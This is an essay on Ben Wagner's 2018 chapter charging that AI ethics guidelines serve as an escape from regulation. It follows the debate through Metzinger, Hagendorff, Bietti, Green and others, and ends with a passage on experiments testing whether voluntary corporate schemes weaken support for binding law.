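# Ben Wagner's "Ethics as an Escape from Regulation" and the charge of AI ethics-washing

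## What Wagner's chapter argues

Ethics-washing is the use of the language or institutions of ethics to look responsible while avoiding scrutiny or binding rules. The word is modeled on "greenwashing", the charge that a company advertises environmental virtues it does not have. By March 2026, the Oxford philosopher Edward Harcourt could assume in *Ethics-washing and Us-washing* (2026) that most people knew the term. A standard citation for it is Wagner's five-page chapter *Ethics as an escape from regulation* (2018), in which he argued that companies and governments had come to treat ethics as an easy alternative to regulating technology.

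Ben Wagner was an assistant professor at the Vienna University of Economics and Business when he wrote the chapter, and directed its Privacy & Sustainable Computing Lab. He developed the text for a Brussels seminar marking ten years since *Profiling the European Citizen*, a book about the computer profiles that companies and governments build of people. It appeared in *Being Profiled* (Bayamlıoğlu, Baraliuc and colleagues, 2018), a collection of short pieces on the same theme from several disciplines. In his abstract, Wagner calls the chapter a "provocation". Sylvie Delacroix uses the same word for her piece in the book, so it probably names the format, and it signals that the chapter may offer limited proof. The book's foreword was sympathetic to Wagner's position. In it, Paul Nemitz, a senior European Commission official writing in a personal capacity, called for technology law that authorities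 can enforce.

### Ethics, self-regulation, rights and law

Wagner assumes readers already know how ethics, law and self-regulation differ. Suppose an employer uses software to sort job applications. Whether it is right to reject people based on a score is an ethical question. The employer may adopt a stricter standard than any statute requires, and nobody can sue it for later dropping that standard. Self-regulation starts when the makers of such software write a common code, promise to test for bias, and decide among themselves what happens to a member that doesn't.

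A fundamental right is a guarantee in law. The ones that matter here are mainly in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, whose Article 21 prohibits discrimination. Binding law is any rule that a court or public authority can enforce against those who break it, such as an equality statute under which the rejected applicant can sue the employer. Fundamental rights are binding law, but they do not always bind the employer directly, and much of Wagner's argument depends on that qualification.

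### Ethics as the new self-regulation

The chapter opens by describing confused policy makers. Almost all of them agree that something must be done about technology, but few can say what. Ethics then becomes a ready-made, "soft" policy option that lends meaning to existing self-regulatory schemes. Wagner writes that in this world "'ethics' is the new 'industry self-regulation.'"

Wagner attributes the choice to governments "unable or unwilling" to regulate properly, and does not say which. A government that cannot yet write a sensible law may use ethical guidelines as a stopgap, while one that could but would rather not is using them to avoid regulating. Wagner exempts the people who "think long and hard" about ethical frameworks from his complaint, which concerns the political use of their work.

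Wagner's first example is Google DeepMind, the London AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company. He reports that a member of its ethics team, speaking on a conference panel, kept stressing how ethically DeepMind behaved while declining any responsibility for a data protection scandal. By his account, she blamed the British government for the sharing of 1.6 million people's health data without a legal basis. An earlier version of the passage, preserved in DataEthics' *Ethics Washing Is When Ethics is A Substitute for Regulation*, places the panel at the Conference on World Affairs in 2018. Wagner does not name the speaker or cite a recording or transcript, so the anecdote rests on his account alone.

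### DeepMind and the Royal Free

Powles and Hodson (2017), in *Google DeepMind and healthcare in an age of algorithms*, reconstructed the deal behind the scandal from contracts and public statements. In September 2015 the Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust, which runs several public hospitals, signed an agreement with Google to share patient records. DeepMind was building Streams, an app that alerts clinicians by phone when a blood test suggests acute kidney injury. From 18 November 2015 the trust sent identifiable records to servers operated on DeepMind's behalf. The records covered every admission, discharge and transfer at the trust's hospitals over more than five years, and nobody had asked the patients or told them.

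The legal justification for sharing the records was weak. UK guidelines let a hospital presume a patient's consent when it passes records to someone involved in that patient's direct care. The trust and DeepMind claimed a direct care relationship with everyone in the dataset, but the dataset included people who had never had a kidney test, people who had long since left the hospital, and some who had died.

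The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), ruled on the case on 3 July 2017. Its announcement, *Royal Free* (2017), reports that the trust failed to comply with the Data Protection Act and puts the number of patients at around 1.6 million. The trust had not adequately informed patients, and the ICO told it to establish a proper legal basis for the project. In a blog post the same day, *Four lessons NHS Trusts can learn from the Royal Free case*, the ICO added that it was not persuaded the test needed 1.6 million records. The trust had assessed the privacy risks only after DeepMind had the data. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the ICO's letter set out breaches of four of the Act's eight principles.

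Wagner's figure and his statement about the missing legal basis are both right, but his anecdote oversimplifies the question of blame. The ICO's finding was against the hospital trust. A&O Shearman's *ICO investigation into the Royal Free's use of patient data*, quoting the regulator's letter, explains that the trust was the "data controller", which decides why and how to use personal data, and DeepMind was the "processor", which acts on the controller's instructions. The unnamed panellist was therefore partly right, because the legally responsible party was a public body, though a hospital trust is not "the British government". Her employer, DeepMind, had already admitted mistakes. On the day of the ruling, Suleyman and King (2017) wrote for the company in *The Information Commissioner, the Royal Free, and what we've learned* that it had underestimated the rules on patient data and had failed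 to make its work accountable to patients and the public.

The case does show a company with several ethics bodies and a project that broke the law. Quartz's *DeepMind now has two ethics groups* listed a new research unit on ethics and society, a secret internal board concerned with long-term AI, and a panel of nine outside experts that had reviewed the company's health work since February 2016. The panel began three months after the transfer of records started.

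The episode is a poorer illustration of ethics replacing law, because Parliament had passed the relevant statute in 1998 and the regulator applied it. It shows instead how lenient binding law can be. The ICO could have fined the trust up to £500,000, but chose an undertaking, a signed promise to comply that the ICO itself says is not a statutory power. Two years later, according to Royal Free London, the regulator had no outstanding concerns about Streams. The trust also pointed out that the app used a simple decision tree and no artificial intelligence. In *Prismall -v- Google UK Limited and another* (2024), the Court of Appeal dismissed a claim on behalf of all 1.6 million patients. Morrison Foerster's *All Class, No Action* explains that not every member of so large a group could show a realistic prospect of establishing a reasonable expectation of privacy.

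### From internet governance to the European Commission

Wagner then turns to internet policy, where he thinks actors play ethics, human rights and regulation off against one another. He warns that a framework that goes beyond the law can also become an opportunity to ignore it. He points to the Internet Governance Forum, an international meeting where participants discuss rules for the internet but cannot put them into effect. He also cites two proposals for a body that would determine who was behind a cyberattack. He describes Microsoft's proposal as giving states a comparatively minor role. The other, from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, left them out.

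These examples support his argument less than he suggests. States are often the suspects in cyberattacks, which is a good reason to keep them off the panel that identifies the attackers, and neither proposal, as he presents it, has anything to do with ethics. The examples support the weaker claim that policy papers of the period often treated the state as a problem.

The chapter's main AI example concerns a public authority, which readers who know the chapter only as an attack on corporate hypocrisy tend to miss. In April 2018 the European Commission announced that it would have ethics guidelines for AI drafted by the end of the year. The Commission is the EU's executive and the one EU institution with the power to propose legislation.

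Wagner quotes a Commission memo under which the guidelines would be written "on the basis of" the Charter and build on a statement by the Commission's own ethics advisers. He finds this confusing and asks why the Commission, if it wants the Charter respected, doesn't simply call for fundamental rights to be implemented in digital technologies. He also objects that the advisers' list of principles includes "completely unrelated aspects such as sustainability" and leaves out freedom of assembly. He is right about the omission but mistaken about sustainability, since Article 37 of the Charter itself requires EU policy to follow the principle of sustainable development.

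The European Commission's full plan, *Artificial Intelligence for Europe* (2018), is more complex than the memo. It describes the guidelines as a "first step", written "with due regard to" the Charter. Self-regulation can supply a first set of benchmarks, but public authorities must make sure that the rules for AI respect fundamental rights. The same section relies on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which was then a month from taking effect, and promises a report on gaps in the liability and safety rules by mid-2019. As for new law on AI, the Commission undertook to monitor developments and to review existing legal frameworks "if necessary", and Wagner's criticism applies to that condition.

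### "Potential fundamental rights"

Wagner bases the most original argument in the chapter on this plan. The Commission uses rights guaranteed by the Charter as the basis for voluntary guidelines, and within those guidelines the rights become ethical imperatives. If a company ignores someone's "right" under the guidelines, that person has no legal recourse. The Commission hints at stricter rules later, without saying what would trigger them or what they would contain. Wagner reasons that it would most likely act only once violations had become frequent and widely known. The rights are therefore "potential" ones, in an instrument that becomes binding "only if it is sufficiently violated". To show the absurdity of this, he asks whether people who care about these rights should violate them so that binding rules arrive sooner.

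Wagner describes the arrangement with a term from political science, the "shadow of hierarchy", meaning the threat that the state will legislate if voluntary conduct falls short. Political scientists usually think this threat makes self-regulation work, because companies behave well to avoid legislation. Wagner argues that the threat is weak if it has no stated conditions. His paradox about well-meaning violators is more rhetorical than real, since such people could lobby or document other people's violations. A company that wants to avoid regulation does have an awkward incentive, because if only public violations lead to legislation, it gains as much from hiding its violations as from having none.

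Wagner writes that the potential rights "certainly cannot be claimed at present". Under the law as it was in 2018, that is true of whatever the guidelines add to existing law, but it would be false of the Charter rights underlying them. The Charter has had the same legal value as the EU treaties since December 2009, and the Court of Justice of the EU uses it to strike down legislation, as it did with the Data Retention Directive in 2014. Non-binding guidelines could not take away that legal force.

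His argument is stronger for private companies. Article 51 addresses the Charter to the EU's institutions, and to member states only when they implement EU law. It does not mention companies. Charter rights usually bind companies through legislation such as the GDPR, which turns the right to data protection into duties for anyone who handles personal data. Sometimes the Court applies a Charter right directly to a private organisation. In *Egenberger*, decided eight days before the Commission published its plan, it held that a job applicant could rely on the Charter's ban on religious discrimination in a claim against a Protestant organisation that had turned her down. But direct application is limited to fields that EU law already covers, and in 2014 the Court had refused it for workers' right to information and consultation.

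In a large area of private conduct, then, an ethics guideline might be the only European text addressed to an AI company. Wagner asks why the Commission did not simply implement fundamental rights, and one answer is that, for much of what companies do, someone has to legislate first. This weakens his claim that the Commission was demoting existing rights to ethics, but it supports his demand that the Commission spell out the legislation it had in mind, which he called "urgently necessary".

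Wagner also predicts that the EU would wait for a series of public violations before regulating, but he offers no precedent for this. The prediction could later be tested against the Commission's 2021 proposal for the EU AI Act.

### Six criteria for taking ethics seriously

Having attacked the misuse of ethics, Wagner declines to give up on it. Law and ethics exist side by side, he writes, and both can improve behaviour. They should meet in the design of technology, where "privacy by design" and "ethical design" already lead to similar practical advice. What he wants is a way to tell serious frameworks from decorative ones. He calls the serious kind "thick" and the decorative kind "thin", whether the framework speaks of ethics or of human rights. A thick approach must meet at least six criteria:

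1. All relevant stakeholders take part, early and regularly.
2. Someone external and independent has oversight, "not necessarily public".
3. Transparent procedures show why the organisation took its decisions.
4. The framework has a stable, non-arbitrary list of standards, with a plausible justification for choosing some values and rights over others.
5. Ethics does not take the place of fundamental rights or human rights.
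6. A clear statement explains how the commitments relate to existing law, and in particular what happens when the two conflict.

A company could satisfy the first four without any action by legislators. A conscientious industry scheme would offer participation, oversight, transparency and stable standards anyway, and the aside "not necessarily public" seems to allow for a private overseer, though it could also mean a confidential one. By July 2017, for example, DeepMind's health business had, on Suleyman and King's account, a strategy for involving patients, nine outside reviewers who were about to publish their findings, and a practice of publishing its contracts with hospitals. It could have adopted any of several published lists of standards, such as the 23 Asilomar principles, which hundreds of researchers and others had signed. None of this would have given the Royal Free a legal basis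 for handing over the records.

Wagner's claim about law is in his last two criteria. The fifth is that ethics must not substitute for rights, and the sixth is that a framework must define its relationship to law. Even these require less than the chapter's title implies. Neither requires a new law, and a company can meet the sixth by promising in one sentence that the law prevails in any conflict. The fifth is harder to satisfy on paper because someone has to judge whether ethics is displacing rights in practice, and Wagner does not say who.

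Wagner also applies the list very quickly. In one sentence, he finds that DeepMind and the Commission's guidelines "have not managed to address many of the challenges", without going through the criteria for either. This verdict was premature for the guidelines. The chapter cites only their announcement, and the outside expert group writing them for the Commission did not publish its first draft until December 2018, the month Mireille Hildebrandt signed the introduction to the finished book. According to the legal news site Mondaq, the draft was explicitly not a substitute for policymaking or regulation. The Commission wrote in *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that the guidelines "build on the existing regulatory framework". Such statements go some way towards meeting the fifth and sixth criteria, at least in words.

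Wagner's example of something close to a thick approach is the GDPR. This is an odd choice for a test of ethical frameworks, because the GDPR is a law backed by fines. It suggests that he was judging them by how closely they resemble law.

### Two borrowed words and a missing link

Both terms in Wagner's subtitle, "From 'ethics-washing' to ethics-shopping?", came from other people. A footnote credits "ethics-washing" to a talk Chris Marsden gave in Cambridge on 29 May 2018, at a conference of the Foundation for Information Policy Research. In *Written evidence (IRN0080)*, submitted to a parliamentary inquiry on regulating the internet, Marsden introduces himself as professor of internet law at the University of Sussex.

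The term "ethics shopping" comes from the 2018 *Statement on Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and 'Autonomous' Systems* by the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission. The group feared that a patchwork of uneven regulation would lead companies to move AI development to regions with lower ethical standards. Most readers now take the term to mean something else. Wagner presents the statement as the group acknowledging a danger in the Commission's own approach. The passage does not support him, because the group criticises uncoordinated regulation in general and does not discuss the planned guidelines, which the Commission announced on the day the statement is dated. Nor was the group offering ethics in place of law, since it also calls for "efficient mechanisms of binding law" and urges the Commission to find out whether new regulation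 is needed.

"Ethics shopping" has come to mean choosing, from many ethical frameworks, the one that constrains the chooser least. That meaning fits Wagner's worry about telling "the many ethical frameworks out there" apart, but he never states it, and he defines neither ethics washing nor ethics shopping. A year later, the philosopher Luciano Floridi (2019) listed ethics shopping first among five risks in digital ethics, using the term to mean mixing and matching principles to suit what one already does.

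The more serious gap is that the chapter does not establish causation. Its title implies that talk of ethics helps somebody escape regulation that would otherwise have come, but Wagner says only that the rise of the ethics debate "runs in parallel to" a growing resistance to any regulation at all. Ethics talk might feed that resistance. Companies already opposed to regulation might take up ethics because it costs them little. Or the same scandals might have produced both, leading some people to demand principles and others to resist new laws. These explanations would all have looked the same to Wagner in 2018, and telling them apart takes evidence about what happens to legislation after the ethical promises have been made.

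## How the charge spread, and the defence of ethics

Wagner's complaint reached a far wider public in April 2019, when Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, made it too. Metzinger advised the European Commission as a member of the High-Level Expert Group, the 52 people who wrote its ethics guidelines for AI. He had taken part in nine months of drafting, while Wagner had judged the guidelines from their announcement.

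### Metzinger and the red lines

Metzinger thought industry had too many seats. His slides for a seminar at the European Parliament in March 2019 list 23 members from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society, with only four philosophers among them. In *No red lines*, Klöver and Fanta added the lobbying associations to the companies and counted 26 industry representatives, exactly half the group. Because the group worked towards consensus, a determined bloc did not need a majority.

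Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, were to define "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should rule out. After several workshops, they had a list that included research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automatic identification of people by their faces, and AI systems that operate in disguise. By Metzinger's account, industry members then insisted that the term "red lines" be removed from the document. Taylor and Dencik (2020), in *Constructing Commercial Data Ethics*, quote his testimony to the Parliament that the word "non-negotiable" had to come out as well. The published guidelines instead describe "tensions" between principles, which developers should weigh and document.

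Metzinger's slides define ethics-washing as organising and cultivating ethical debates in order to delay, avoid or replace regulation. He repeated the charge in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel*, writing that industry does this "to buy time". The longer the debate lasts, the longer a company can operate before a law interferes. According to extracts in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, he called the guidelines "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague", and the ethics debates "elegant public decorations for a large-scale investment strategy".

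In the same article, Metzinger called the guidelines "the best in the world on the subject" and said that the United States and China had nothing comparable. In *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), a colleague who had worked with him on drafts for the group quotes him as also calling the text's legal anchoring in European fundamental values "excellent". Metzinger objected that the group had removed the concrete prohibitions and that nobody could enforce what remained, whereas Wagner had feared that ethics would push fundamental rights aside.

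The published account comes mostly from people who lost the argument over the red lines, and industry's side is largely missing. Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC, who also sat on the group, said that fellow member Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl had made sure the red lines were removed. Bonefeld-Dahl, who headed Digitaleurope, a lobby association that includes Google, Amazon and Microsoft, declined to comment to Klöver and Fanta.

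There is still a reasonable case for the deletion. An unelected panel with half its members from industry, writing a voluntary handbook, is an odd body to ban anything, and prohibitions arguably belong with legislators. The group's next document fits that reading. Its policy recommendations, sent to the Commission in June 2019, restored the red lines and called for a ban on the mass scoring of individuals by AI. In *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics* (2019), Daly, Hagendorff and colleagues, including Wagner, accept that this may weaken the charge of ethics-washing, but they still find the earlier omission significant.

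The dispute was also not simply between industry and ethicists. A Zalando employee had helped write the red lines. The group also cut a section on long-term risks, such as AI systems that become conscious or escape human control, under pressure from two academics, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, who threatened to withdraw if it stayed in. Only a footnote remains.

The group was also supposed to advise on legislation, but it suspended that discussion in November 2018 for fear that the ethics guidelines would be late. This is the best evidence in Klöver and Fanta's report that work on ethics delayed work on law. The group lost months of discussion, but it still delivered its recommendations in June 2019, when the Commission wanted them.

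In 2019, Metzinger wanted both binding rules from legislators and ethical debate led by universities. In *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background, he and Mark Coeckelbergh, another philosopher in the group, assessed the Commission's White Paper of February 2020, its first outline of AI legislation. They thought its strongest proposal was a legal requirement to check AI products before sale. They also complained that ethics was now "completely absent", and regretted that the Commission had ignored the group's proposal for 720 professorships in AI ethics. Academics have their own interest in such a proposal, but it is consistent with Metzinger's position in 2019.

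Metzinger did not invent the term "ethics-washing", but he did so much to spread it that some people now think he did, and You On AI Field Guide's *Ethics Washing* credits him with it. Wagner took the word from a talk Marsden gave before the expert group first met. *Digital ethicswashing* (Schultz, Conti and Seele, 2024) says more cautiously that the issue has grown since Metzinger's criticism. Metzinger's slides include both terms in Wagner's subtitle without naming Wagner.

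### From one committee to a whole field

Thilo Hagendorff, an ethicist at the University of Tübingen, extended the criticism from one set of guidelines to many. For *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), he searched six databases for documents from the previous five years and picked 21 that covered AI ethics broadly and had mattered in international debate. He classed eight as industry documents, including Microsoft's, which was 75 words long. He then recorded which of more than 20 topics each document discussed.

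Privacy, accountability and fairness each appeared in 17 of the 21 documents. Hagendorff noticed that the most common topics were those for which engineers had, or could develop, technical fixes. Only two documents discussed protection for whistleblowers, and one discussed the hidden labour and resources that AI requires, such as data labelling and energy. Only the Montréal Declaration, which came out of a university, discussed democratic control of AI. Hagendorff was wrong to report that none of the 21 discussed existential threats, because the Asilomar principles, which are on his list, call for planning against them.

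Hagendorff argues that guidelines are popular because nobody can enforce them. Companies like ethics because it is weak, he says, and their guidelines give legislators the impression that self-regulation is enough and no specific laws are needed. For this he cites the American law professor Ryan Calo, not Wagner, so the idea had more than one source. A table of topics cannot test this claim, because it is about what legislators come to believe. Hagendorff says that he approaches the question of implementation "from a theoretical perspective".

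Ben Green, then at the University of Michigan, gave the charge its fullest academic statement in *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (2021). He defines ethics-washing as embracing the language of ethics to defuse criticism and resist regulation, "without committing to ethical behavior". Because of this last condition, his definition excludes a company that publishes principles to head off a law and then keeps to them scrupulously. Metzinger's definition would still count this as ethics-washing, since the company's aim was to avoid regulation.

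Green also has some evidence of motive. He quotes an ethnography of Silicon Valley by Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd, who found it "a routine experience" at ethics events to hear ethics described as self-regulation that would stave off government regulation. Green compares the deleted red lines with the 1975 Asilomar conference on the dangers of genetic engineering. The organisers kept biological warfare and human genetic engineering off the agenda, and the participants presented what remained as a technical problem for biologists to manage.

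Taylor and Dencik's fieldwork between 2014 and 2019 suggests more mixed motives. Some people they met saw ethical discussion as a way to keep the digital economy running without interruption from law. Others used it to contain damage to a company's reputation, or treated it as a branch of corporate social responsibility. They found "considerable variation between firms". Their last round of interviews, which addressed this subject most directly, included only two company employees who ran ethics programmes.

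Rodrigo Ochigame, a former member of an AI ethics group at the MIT Media Lab, went further than any of them. In December 2019 he wrote that the whole discourse of "ethical AI" served a Silicon Valley effort to avoid enforceable restrictions. In Green's account of the dispute that followed, some critics objected that Ochigame had left out the many scholars and activists who use ethics to expose harm. But several scholars who might have been expected to raise that objection, including Safiya Noble and Ruha Benjamin, sided with Ochigame. Benjamin added that many of them did not call their work "ethical AI" anyway.

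### The defence of ethics

In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, the legal scholar Elettra Bietti (2020) accepts that companies misuse the word "ethics" to support deregulation and self-regulation. But she worries that their critics have come to accept the companies' meaning of the word. If critics take ethics to mean a board or a list of principles, they extend their contempt for the board to moral philosophy, which Bietti calls ethics bashing.

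Bietti finds at least three misunderstandings behind it:

- People take philosophy for a communications strategy, a façade over bad behaviour.
- They see it as an alternative to political representation and organising, so that time spent on one is lost to the other.
- They dismiss it as ivory-tower theorising about problems that need practical answers.

Against all three, Bietti describes ethics as a mode of inquiry, a way of evaluating competing policies. It does not favour self-regulation or any other arrangement in advance. Someone who asks whether an employer can fairly reject job applicants on a software score may conclude that the employer should explain its decisions, or that no employer can be trusted to police itself and Parliament should legislate. Both are ethical judgements. Anyone who says that law should come before ethics is also making a moral argument, usually about fairness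 or democratic legitimacy.

The main critics would agree with most of this. Wagner exempted people who think hard about ethical frameworks from his criticism, Metzinger is a philosopher who wanted hundreds more ethicists, and Green calls moral philosophy "essential to studying and improving technology". Bietti's warning applies better to the scholars who gave up the word "ethics" altogether. Green shares her concern and tells critics that moral philosophy has much to offer them. He also warns philosophers that defending ethics may make the corporate version more respectable.

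That second warning points to a possibility Bietti's argument leaves open, that inquiry can be valuable in itself and still serve to make its funder look good. In *When There's no Fun in Funding*, Herzog, Hoijtink and colleagues tell a story, which they say comes from a real case, about an assistant professor who refused to be ethics adviser to a surveillance project because she thought its aims conflicted with human rights. Although her reasoning was sound, the applicants listed her as the adviser anyway, the project won its grant, and the funding agency did not answer her complaint. The authors want academics to agree on which collaborations to refuse, so that a sponsor cannot move on to the next ethicist.

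Floridi, who had objected to the passage on long-term risks, defends a more limited role for ethics. In 2018 he distinguished "hard ethics", the moral reasoning that helps to shape law, from "soft ethics", which takes existing law and human rights as given and concerns what an organisation should do beyond them. For example, an employer whose hiring software meets every legal requirement might still ask whether it owes rejected applicants an explanation. Because soft ethics relies on existing law, Floridi considered it appropriate only where that law is already broadly good, and he thought that the EU, with its new privacy law, met that test. Where the law is bad or missing, people need hard ethics, which includes making the case for legislation.

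In principle this hardly conflicts with Wagner's position. He ends his chapter by warning that treating ethics as an alternative to regulation harms ethics itself, as well as rights and technology. He also wants every framework to explain how it relates to the law, which soft ethics does clearly. He and Floridi disagree mainly about whether European law in 2018 was good enough to build on. Floridi thought it was, while Wagner considered further legislation urgent. Floridi's condition also has to be judged honestly, and a company that prefers voluntary rules has an incentive to find the existing law adequate.

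### Politics or human rights

Gijs van Maanen of Tilburg University thinks the defenders of ethics are not critical enough of their own discipline. If companies can misuse ethics so easily, he argues, part of the fault may lie in the kind of ethics on offer, which consists largely of lists of principles. His example is a paper by Floridi and Josh Cowls. They worried that too many lists were causing confusion and encouraging ethics-shopping, so they compared six existing lists and produced a new one.

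Van Maanen looks for an alternative in the work of Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin, who took part in a US commission on research with human subjects in the 1970s. Its members came from very different backgrounds and could usually agree on what to do in a particular case, but they disagreed when they had to explain which principles justified the decision. Jonsen and Toulmin concluded that moral reasoning works best from case to case, as in the older tradition of casuistry. Van Maanen adds a political element from the philosopher Raymond Geuss, arguing that an ethicist should first find out how a technology came about and how power works around it, then learn from comparable cases, and admit that others may use the results for their own ends.

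This would make it harder for a company to adopt a page of principles and carry on as before. But cases can be chosen selectively too. In the seventeenth century, Blaise Pascal attacked the casuists for bending moral rules to fit the situation, which is close to what people now call ethics-shopping. Van Maanen knows this history and recognises that casuistry depended on strong institutions to tell good judgement from bad. A technology company has no such institution unless somebody outside creates it.

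In a 2020 chapter subtitled "An End to Ethics Washing", Karen Yeung, Andrew Howes and Ganna Pogrebna propose replacing the competing lists of ethical principles with international human rights, which already have courts and case law behind them. Developers would have to consider those rights throughout the design of a system, consult the people it affects, test it, and keep records that outsiders could check. An independent regulator would have legal powers to investigate and punish. The proposal is close to Wagner's six criteria but stricter on oversight, which Wagner would apparently have let a private panel carry out.

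The regulator cannot exist without a statute, so the proposal describes what good legislation would contain but not how to get it past opponents. Rights need interpretation just as principles do, but they have the advantage that a court can settle what they mean, whereas a company usually interprets its own principles.

Wagner influenced these writers, but selectively. Van Maanen cites him for the point that companies use ethics to wash away concerns about their behaviour. That point is in Wagner's chapter, but Van Maanen's summary omits governments, which the chapter also covers. Metzinger included them, telling the journalists Klöver and Fanta that politicians, too, sometimes use ethics as a substitute for regulation. Klöver and Fanta suggested Germany's Data Ethics Commission as an example, but it turned out to be a poor one, because the commission called for binding rules on algorithms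 in October 2019.

### From "ethics" to "safety"

In *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) studied OpenAI's public language from December 2015 to July 2025. Their definition of ethics-washing draws on Bietti and van Maanen, among others. They collected 424 articles from the company's website and counted the words belonging to 75 concepts in each year. They also used software to group related phrases into themes, and read every article that mentioned ethics. For comparison, they examined 180 research publications that OpenAI staff had written or co-written.

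Only 16 of the 424 articles, or 3.8 per cent, contained "ethics" or a related word such as "ethical". In 2024, the peak year, the researchers counted 7 uses of "ethics", against 687 of "safe" or "safety" and 386 of "risk". The article with the most references to ethics announced a new chief compliance officer, whose previous job title at Uber included the word. Of the 52 research articles OpenAI had filed under "Ethics & Safety", 7 used "ethics" in the text. The word was more common in the research publications, at 17.2 per cent, and two of the three papers that used it most had outside co-authors.

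The yearly counts of "ethics" add up to 16, but the researchers' own reading of the articles implies at least 21 uses, so the two tallies cannot be measuring the same thing. The researchers also report raw totals, which rise when a company publishes more. Neither problem could account for a gap of nearly a hundred to one.

Wilfley and colleagues conclude that there is "significant ethics washing", which is harder to accept of a company that hardly uses the language of ethics. They answer that talk of "safety" now serves the same purpose, while steering attention towards technical risk and away from justice and the people AI affects. They may be right, but word counts cannot establish it, because the charge can fit a company whether or not it talks about ethics. One would also have to know whether the talk of safety replaced safe conduct or helped the company avoid regulation.

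Geoff Mulgan, a British policy scholar who once advised Tony Blair, also extends the charge from ethics to safety, with fewer reservations. In *The AI distraction playbook*, Mulgan (2026) lists seven moves by which he thinks the industry has avoided regulation: distract, amplify, mystify, feint, co-opt, threaten and block. Wagner's complaint comes under the first. Mulgan says companies fund ethics centres in universities, "but never centres on governance", and work on the safety of their models, nearly always as an alternative to legislation. This work occupies able people who might otherwise have designed enforceable rules. His main example is the government institute for testing AI models that Britain launched at its Bletchley summit in 2023. He calls its work important but says it covers only a tiny fraction of the risks.

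Mulgan's second move, "amplify", reverses one of Metzinger's complaints. In 2019 Metzinger objected that the expert group had deleted its warning about long-term risks. Mulgan objects that technology companies talk about the end of humanity so much that journalists and politicians neglect facial recognition and copyright. Both could be right about the time when they wrote, but neither silence about distant risks nor constant talk of them can be a reliable sign of ethics-washing.

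Mulgan offers little proof that any of this made legislators hold back, and he acknowledges that China and the EU legislated anyway. *The AI distraction machine*, an earlier version of the essay, reports that about 3,500 lobbyists work on AI in Washington and that the industry spent more than $40 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026. Companies with these resources can oppose a bill directly, so it is hard to tell how much their ethics centres add to their influence.

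## Do voluntary ethics rules delay binding law?

Wagner's title assumes that voluntary action lowers the pressure for binding law, which then comes later or is weaker than it would have been. This effect is called displacement, though economists and political scientists also write of "preemption" or "crowding out". It is hard to prove, because a parliament that does nothing after companies publish principles may never have meant to act.

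Documents are sometimes enough to show whether voluntary rules delayed a law. In 1998 European carmakers promised to cut the average carbon dioxide emissions of new cars to 140 grams per kilometre by 2008. The European Commission accepted the promise and said it would propose a law if they failed. It announced legislation in 2007, when it was clear they would miss the target, and the law followed in 2009. AI ethics guidelines rarely come with such an explicit agreement. Without one, researchers can compare countries or industries that had voluntary rules with similar ones that did not, or run an experiment that tells people about a voluntary scheme and measures whether they still want a law.

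### Experiments on voters, activists and officials

The most direct experiments come from environmental policy. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) argued that companies can use modest voluntary measures to head off stricter law. They tested this on voters, activists and government officials in the United States. The samples, described in the paper's appendix, were 1,708 members of the public, 2,374 people connected with the Audubon Society (a bird conservation group), 1,722 signatories of an online climate petition, and two groups of officials (923 and 608 people).

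Participants first said whether the government should take a drastic step, such as banning the sale of bluefin tuna. The researchers then repeated the question, asking participants to suppose that tuna companies had voluntarily stopped fishing in part of the waters where the species lives. The companies gave up 40 per cent of those waters in the demanding version and 20 per cent in the weak one. The researchers also varied whether all the companies took part or only half. The other issues were fuel efficiency, genetically modified food, insecticides, plastic packaging and wind turbines.

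The researchers measured support for the law on a scale from 0 to 100. When every company joined a demanding scheme, support fell by about 20 points among the Audubon affiliates and 11 or 12 among the first group of officials. When every company joined a weak scheme, it fell by 13 to 16 points among the affiliates and 7 to 10 among the officials. When only half the companies joined, support fell by 3 points at most, however demanding the scheme.

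With the second group of officials, the researchers tested smaller differences in the share of companies taking part. Support fell by 12 to 16 points when all companies participated, but by only 7 to 11 when 95 per cent did. The general public paid even less attention to what the schemes required. In two follow-up experiments in 2018, with about 2,000 people each, participants did not distinguish demanding schemes from weak ones.

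In a short summary of the research, Malhotra (2019) concluded that "industry-wide greenwashing may be effective". He also reported simulations in which supporters of regulation won 68 per cent of the time when companies did nothing, 16 per cent when they all adopted a weak scheme, and 4 per cent when they all adopted a demanding one. These simulations do not show that legislators dropped any actual law.

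The survey results have limits too. Most of the laws in question were outright bans, and someone who hears that tuna companies have left 40 per cent of the waters unfished may reasonably find a ban less necessary, without being deceived. Displacement therefore doesn't prove ethics-washing, because a voluntary scheme can also reduce demand for law by solving part of the problem. The tuna question also presupposed that the companies would do as they had agreed, while critics of AI ethics doubt that companies will keep such commitments.

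Some of the gap between full and partial participation arose because each respondent considered both. When Malhotra and colleagues used only the first scenario each respondent considered on the first issue, full participation lowered support among the first group of officials by 9 points and half participation lowered it by 4. Only 11 per cent of that group worked at the federal level, where a tuna ban would be decided, but the effects did not vary much by level of government.

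If the result carries over to AI, DeepMind's ethics bodies are a weaker example for Wagner's argument. They belonged to one company, and one company's good conduct should hardly reduce demand for a law that covers the whole industry. A code signed by every leading AI company would be more likely to reduce that demand, even if it required little of them.

### When a promise raises support for law

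Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, found instead that when companies announce they have adopted a practice, public support for legislation can increase, though the effect depended on people's political orientation. Their two studies covered corporate practices such as sustainable forestry and cage-free eggs. An announcement might reassure people that companies are dealing with the problem, or it might alert them to a problem that needs a law.

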